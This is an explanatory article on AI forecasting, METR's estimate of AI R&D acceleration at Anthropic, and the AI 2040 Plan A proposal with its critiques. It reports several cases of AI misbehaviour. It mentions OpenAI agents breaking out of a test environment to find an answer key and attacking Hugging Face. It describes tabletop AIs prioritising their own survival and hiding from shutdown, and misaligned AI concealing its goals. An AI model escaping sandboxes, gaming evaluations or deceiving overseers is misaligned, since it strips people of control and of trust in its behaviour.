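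The evidence for the growth rate is weaker. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which implies that uplift minus one doubled about every two months. But the earlier figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool, and the later one is a geometric mean from a different survey. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt asked exactly how the survey question was worded and how long people had spent answering it. Kokotajlo's figure of five months makes some allowance for these problems. He chose it partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower than the surveys implied.

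The forecasters also extrapolated the leading AI company's revenue. Their methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for the automated coder, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift inputs.

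In the August update, the group also specified that its forecasts now assumed AI development would go as fast as technically feasible. Until then, it had not been clear about whether its dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down.

### How the group graded its own scenario

The dated numbers in *AI 2027* provide another check on the timelines. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates a pace of progress for each one, where 100% means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 50% means half as fast. In February 2026 the overall estimate was about 65%. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo considered that a worse measure.

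The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the 85% that AI 2027 predicted. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the leading company's did in the scenario. Its revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. The time horizons METR measured grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the faulty curve on the scenario's website.

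AI's effect on the speed of research was well behind the scenario's forecast, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. This effect deserves more attention than company valuations or benchmark scores because all of the scenario's 2027 plot depends on it.

In August the group put the overall pace at 70–90% of the scenario's. The figure may have risen partly because the group dropped old predictions from the calculation, including its benchmark predictions for mid-2025, where it had clearly missed on SWE-bench. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

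The group's largest numerical error was in public salience, or how much AI is on people's minds. Its chosen survey showed no increase, although the group thinks AI has plainly become more prominent and that the survey may have been a poor measure. The scenario was also wrong about China, since the group saw no sign that Beijing had merged the country's AI research into one national effort by mid-2026. The group did find the predicted six-month Chinese lag about right, and one analysis put it at seven months. In the group's view, American companies also had weaker security than the fictional OpenBrain, because Anthropic and OpenAI could not yet reliably defend against criminal hacking groups and disgruntled insiders.

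The group graded its own forecasts, but few other forecasters erred in the same direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress than occurred. AI company leaders were the main exception, and they were only a little too optimistic.

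### METR's study of Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published an estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, had spent August 12 to October 29 at the company, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

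METR measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. It found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The result includes unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate without the newest ones was about 1.7 times. He adds that the scores of public models alone are also consistent with an unchanged pace apart from a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos, which was released as a preview in April.

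The estimate depends a good deal on how the benchmarks are analyzed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1x to 2.9x across different methods, and 1.4x when METR included models from other companies. METR said this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The tests mostly have clear right answers, so the results may not carry over to messier work.

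METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check this guess properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

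The AI Futures Project calculated from these figures that the speed-up due to AI was about 1.7x. A pace of 1.9x is 0.9 above normal, and 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, which gives 1.72x. Speeding up overall progress this much is a much larger effect than making each researcher 1.7 times as productive. Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments, and part of AI progress comes from computing power that they do not produce.

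### The return to 2027

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a 1.7x speed-up was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. These forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose. If companies or governments did so, the absence of such an AI in 2027 would not count against the forecasts.

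The group reached the new date in several ways. Extending recent gains in research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated the company's research tasks gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. None of these estimates allows for AI speeding up progress further.

The forecasters also ran the AI Futures Model and kept only the simulations that showed a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026. The median run reaches a superhuman AI researcher in February 2027, or somewhat later if the runs must also show a 1.2x speed-up in May 2026. This method relies on simulations that the model's authors had considered very unlikely three months earlier. They explored why the model had missed but reached no firm conclusion. If the model lacks something important, the runs that match METR's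 number may do so by chance and be a poor guide to the following year.

Others changed their forecasts too. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thought an AI takeover was possible within six to 12 months, and that Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence by 2030.

Karthik Tadepalli published an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but had second thoughts within weeks. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR ruled out computing power for training as the main cause of the acceleration, but not computing power for experiments. If that grew at twice its usual rate, a model by Greenblatt predicts 1.24 times faster progress with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks computing power for experiments very likely did grow faster than usual, since a company whose researchers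 become more productive has good reason to let them run more experiments.

This is a serious gap in the case for 1.7x, but it does not make AI's contribution small. If the two effects multiply, dividing 1.9x by 1.24x leaves about 1.5x for AI and everything else, and Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. Tadepalli also has no figure for what Anthropic spent, and infers the extra growth from the company's incentives.

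Tadepalli then questions the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff reported, which reached 12x in informal polls on the company's chat system in October 2026. In an earlier explainer, Tadepalli needed only a 7x speed-up to account for most of the acceleration. But even 7x has the strange implication that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up the best AI models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade-off, the median answer was 40% of staff or 30% of computing power. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply a speed-up of only 1.3x, which would make overall progress 10–12% faster.

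Other evidence lies between these extremes. In a May survey by METR (2026), people said that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times, so reports of speed probably overstate the benefit. But the OpenAI question compared the best current models with GPT-5.2, an older model, so the answers exclude whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed.

A July analysis by METR (2026) started from an eightfold rise in the amount of code Anthropic's researchers produced. If coding used to take half their time, a standard economic formula gives a total speed-up of the square root of 8, or about 2.8x, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Inflated polls weaken the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration, but they do not affect the 1.9x figure, which METR measured from benchmark scores.

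Google DeepMind's recent progress is another problem for the group's account. In the six months to November, its public models went from far behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic to roughly level with them. Tadepalli asks how DeepMind could catch up if stronger internal models were driving progress at the other two companies, but grants that it may still trail on unreleased models, which would weaken the point.

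The most important objection is that progress could stall after AI automates its own research. Becoming as good as top experts in every other field may require data from those fields that is slow to collect, or skill at tasks with no clear right answer. METR studied only AI research, so its report gives people who already expected such a stall no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but has not examined it closely. The group's model includes the step from research ability to general ability, but the group called that conversion "very rough" in its December 2025 write-up. The conversion affects the 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 but not the forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

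## Tabletop exercises, the AI 2040 plan and advice to governments

The group's latest forecasts assume that nobody slows AI down on purpose. To explore what happens when people try, it runs tabletop exercises, and in July 2026 it published a plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040. Since its forecasts returned to 2027, it has wanted AI research to pause as soon as possible.

### How the exercises work

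About 25 tabletop exercises informed *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo said in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that the group had run about 100 by July 2026. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes taking part in one. It had a dozen players, who drew on their own experience in fields such as AI and national security. One played the US President, another played the chief of staff, and a third represented everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, during which AI improved at the pace described in *AI 2027*.

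Adler played the AI and rolled dice to determine its values. His AI would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if the two conflicted, though it wasn't evil. From then on, the outcome depended on what the players tried and on how the facilitator, a member of the *AI 2027* team, judged the results. Other groups can change the starting point. Sentient Futures ran the exercise once unchanged, then rewrote it to study what AI might mean for animals.

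The exercises are useful for finding moves and conflicts that a lone writer, who controls every character, would miss. For example, players representing the US and China have agreed to unplug their data centers in many games, though not most, and usually too late, after a superintelligent AI had gone rogue. In one Washington game, the players took months to shut down servers all over the world, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers.

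Kokotajlo takes these games as a sign that governments will consider drastic options once events become frightening enough. The games are poor evidence of how likely that is, because the group sets the pace of AI progress and supplies the facilitator, and players lose no money or votes by shutting down an imaginary data center. Kokotajlo was also speaking from memory, though even a careful count of outcomes would describe only how people play. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) gives a more systematic account of a different game, Intelligence Rising, based on what its facilitators saw in 43 games over four years.

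### What Plan A proposes

*AI 2040: Plan A* is another detailed scenario, written by five of the group's staff and Ryan Greenblatt. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it a recommendation, "*not* a prediction", and the least bad plan they know of, though they intend its later chapters to predict what would follow if governments adopted the plan. In July they put the chance of governments adopting it, or something like it, at 5–20%. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that it was worth recommending what would actually be good even if the audience probably wouldn't listen.

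The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* plan assumes that companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years. It argues that if they race, either people will lose control of the AI or a tiny group will control both it and everyone else. The plan also assumes that making superintelligence safe will take years. Kokotajlo's main reason is that a misaligned AI smart enough to know its situation can hide its goals until it no longer needs to, so developers can't simply fix each failure as it appears. Finally, the plan assumes that fast AI progress needs huge data centers, which governments can find and inspect.

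In the story, AI dominates the 2028 US election, and Washington and Beijing make a deal in 2029. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the plan, explains how the deal would work in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They then trace existing chips through sales records and look for data centers that use as much power as a city. The group estimates that this would find 98.5% of existing chips. The chips go to licensed sites, where each side's inspectors can check what the other is running. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop and, according to Kokotajlo, would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center.

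AI companies would also have to publish their research, including training methods and live logs from their research data centers. Customers' conversations would stay private, and companies would keep the models' weights secret to prevent terrorists from removing the safeguards. Kokotajlo prefers publication to monthly government inspections because a company could misbehave between visits or pass off dangerous training as safety work. Rival companies would recognize such training sooner than inspectors would. Open research would also let companies in many countries catch up, so that no single company or government would have a monopoly.

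AI keeps improving in the early 2030s, under a limit that both countries raise together. In the middle of the decade, the countries stop at TED-AI, which is about the level of top human experts. Vast numbers of these AIs then work on alignment inside secure data centers. AIs from other companies watch them, and people can still read their reasoning. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have paid work, the economy is growing by as much as 100% a year, and everyone receives a share of the proceeds. Around 2040, once researchers are confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give the AIs the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

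Alexander gives several reasons not to wait much longer: arms-control agreements tend to collapse, better chips and algorithms will eventually let small laboratories train dangerous AI, and a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips might succeed after a decade or more. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even with Plan A in place. Given the July odds of adoption, the chance that the world both adopts the plan and avoids total catastrophe is only 4–17%.

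The group compares Plan A with four other choices that an American president might make:

| Plan | What the US does | Why the group prefers Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| B | Slows down a little and sabotages Chinese AI | Leads to conflict with China |
| C | Uses up its lead over China on safety measures | Buys only a few months |
| D | Races as fast as it can | Leaves no time to solve alignment |
| S | Joins a worldwide shutdown of advanced AI development | Hard to win support for and unlikely to last |

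### Mutually assured compute destruction

The delay is itself dangerous because the world keeps building data centers, so if the deal collapsed, a race to superintelligence would be much faster than one in 2029. AI 2040 therefore proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which the US and China can each destroy the data centers that the other has built since the deal. New chips would stop working unless they kept receiving codes from the rival country. The US might also build its data centers in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's data centers without attacking the other's territory.

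Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had already described a related idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rival states sabotage any country that tries to dominate AI alone. Under Plan A, the two countries would prepare for the sabotage together, so that it would be less likely to start a war.

Tom Davidson, who gave feedback on a draft, doubts that this would work. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, he starts from the group's own estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion, a takeoff driven by AI improving itself, about five times as fast. In the scenario, computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. For a takeoff that would have lasted a year:

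2033: 5² = 25 times as fast, or about 15 days

2040: 5⁴ = 625 times as fast, or about 14 hours

Inspectors would therefore have to detect cheating almost at once, and the other side would have to act before the cheater could copy its AI elsewhere. Davidson worries most that the other side would choose not to act. Under Plan A, China could be deterred from punishing an American violation because the US would destroy China's data centers in return, just as fear of retaliation keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other. The cheater could also rebuild quickly unless the other side destroyed the cheater's chip factories and robots too, and by then these would make up most of the physical economy.

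Kokotajlo wants destruction to be very costly, so that neither government threatens it over something like a tariff. But a government will also hesitate to carry out a threat that costly, and a few days' hesitation could be too long. Publishing research logs helps with detection but doesn't reduce this hesitation. To avoid the delay, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval.

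Davidson leans toward a different plan, in which governments ban new chip factories and data centers and let software improve slowly. If that went badly, they could add computing power later, which is much easier than persuading people to destroy it. But software leaks more easily to secret projects, and smaller models may have to rely on reasoning that people can't read. He isn't sure which plan is safer and remains sympathetic to Plan A.

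Many national security experts worry about secret projects, so the group worked through an example in which China hides smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric power station, and concluded that the project would be too slow to overtake the public ones. Kokotajlo adds that if so few chips could produce superintelligence in two years, today's companies could do it in months, and the current race would be even more dangerous than he thinks. That is a good reply to people who would rather race, but the deal would still be unsafe if a small secret project could succeed.

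### Would anyone agree to it?

Kokotajlo concedes that China probably would not sign today. He thinks its leaders don't take loss of control very seriously and believe that time is on their side. They might change their minds after more accidents, or if they realize that they won't catch up before superintelligence arrives. Salib's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal to slow AI down if the deal keeps China permanently in second place.

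Plan A partly addresses China's side of this. It makes American research public and, by Davidson's figures, cuts the US lead in computing power from 10:1 to less than 2:1 by 2040. But that makes it harder to win support for the plan in Washington. If the deal broke down and nobody destroyed the data centers, China would be much better placed to win the race than it is now. Davidson fears that this could end in a global dictatorship, though he thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of dictatorship.

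Richard Ngo, who also helped critique the plan before publication, thinks domestic concerns may shape AI policy more than the race with China does. Kokotajlo largely agrees. He now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and negotiate if China races ahead, instead of waiting for a deal.

Mowshowitz collected many other reactions in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The writer Ramez Naam called the plan "a recipe for authoritarianism" and said it violates at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and privacy. The plan's defenders reply that racing would concentrate power far more. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, sees some merit in the design because a country could not shut down its rivals' computers without losing its own.

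The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok objected to the downsides of delay. He asked what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making the models of 2026 safe, and argued that companies improve alignment anyway because customers want AI they can control. Larsen answered that the plan lets AI advance quickly to the level of top experts and pauses development only then. Alexander added that the economy grows much faster in the "slow" scenario than most opponents of a slowdown expect without one.

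Both replies depend on AI being as powerful as the group thinks. If it isn't, the controls on chips and research would be a heavy burden with little benefit, and Mowshowitz agrees that people who don't expect superintelligence soon should oppose the plan. Buterin is unsure whether AI will be that powerful. He proposes that both sides agree now on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make them more open to a slowdown. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honor such an agreement.

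Nate Soares of MIRI thinks Plan A is too permissive. He expects that people and AIs working together on alignment will settle on wrong answers and press ahead. He still thinks the plan is worth trying, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut down development.

### Slowing down American companies

Plan A's deal comes in 2029, but in November 2026 the group expected AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027, two years before that. Most of the group's recent advice is therefore about what the US can do without waiting for China.

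In July, Kokotajlo suggested requiring AI companies to use 80% of their computing power for serving customers and only 20% for research and training. He guessed that this would slow progress by 25–50%. He expected China to gain little ground, because so much of its progress comes from copying American work.

Kokotajlo went further on September 30, when he testified before a US Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said that OpenAI and Anthropic use around half of their computing power for AI research and development. He proposed cutting this share to, for example, 10%. A company would then have a fifth as much computing power for research and 80% more for everything else, including customers and safety work. He gave a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028.

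Kokotajlo also asked for much more transparency, citing a recent incident in which about a thousand OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had broken out of a test environment to look for an answer key. He said there had been several such rogue groups, but OpenAI had let METR investigate only one incident and had given it six days on site.

By then, some company leaders were calling for a slowdown. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Kokotajlo told the senators that the companies had not yet meaningfully done so. He said a real slowdown would show up as a downward bend in the trend toward automated AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI.

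On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks. The next day, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer than the estimate.

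He was more positive about waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model for AI research. Anthropic is trying one of 14 days. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout takeoff would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four. Amodei recommends a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days, which would delay them by about two months and 3.5–5 months respectively, assuming the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements to a model. These estimates come from the group's modeling, which had badly underestimated the speed-up METR reported in November, so the comparison between policies is probably more reliable than the exact numbers.

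Amodei still considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so slowing down at home can't be enough. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the US is serious, and then negotiate Plan A or a worldwide shutdown. If China insisted on racing, the US would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race and try to slow China down, as in Plan B.

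### The debate with Ege Erdil

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated these questions with Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November. Patel (2026) writes in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the two agreed on much more than he had expected. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

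Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself quickly without more computing power or real-world data. Erdil doubts that better software alone could deliver about ten years of progress in six months. Kokotajlo thinks progress would probably speed up a great deal once AI does all the research, and that weaknesses such as needing far more examples than a person does to learn something would soon disappear.

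Kokotajlo and Erdil both think that even a 20% chance is high enough to require a serious plan. They also agree that the US should stop antagonizing China if it may need a treaty with it. But Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. They also differ over how well AIs would treat people they far outnumber and outthink, and over how reassuring it is that today's models mostly seem nice. Kokotajlo expects misaligned AIs to be in charge within a couple of years unless companies slow down substantially, though he doesn't think it likely that everyone will be dead by then.

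Their predictions for 2027 will be easier to check. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to become fully automated that year. Erdil, whose median estimate for when all work will be automated is 2040, expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and robots that can fold laundry about as fast as a person.
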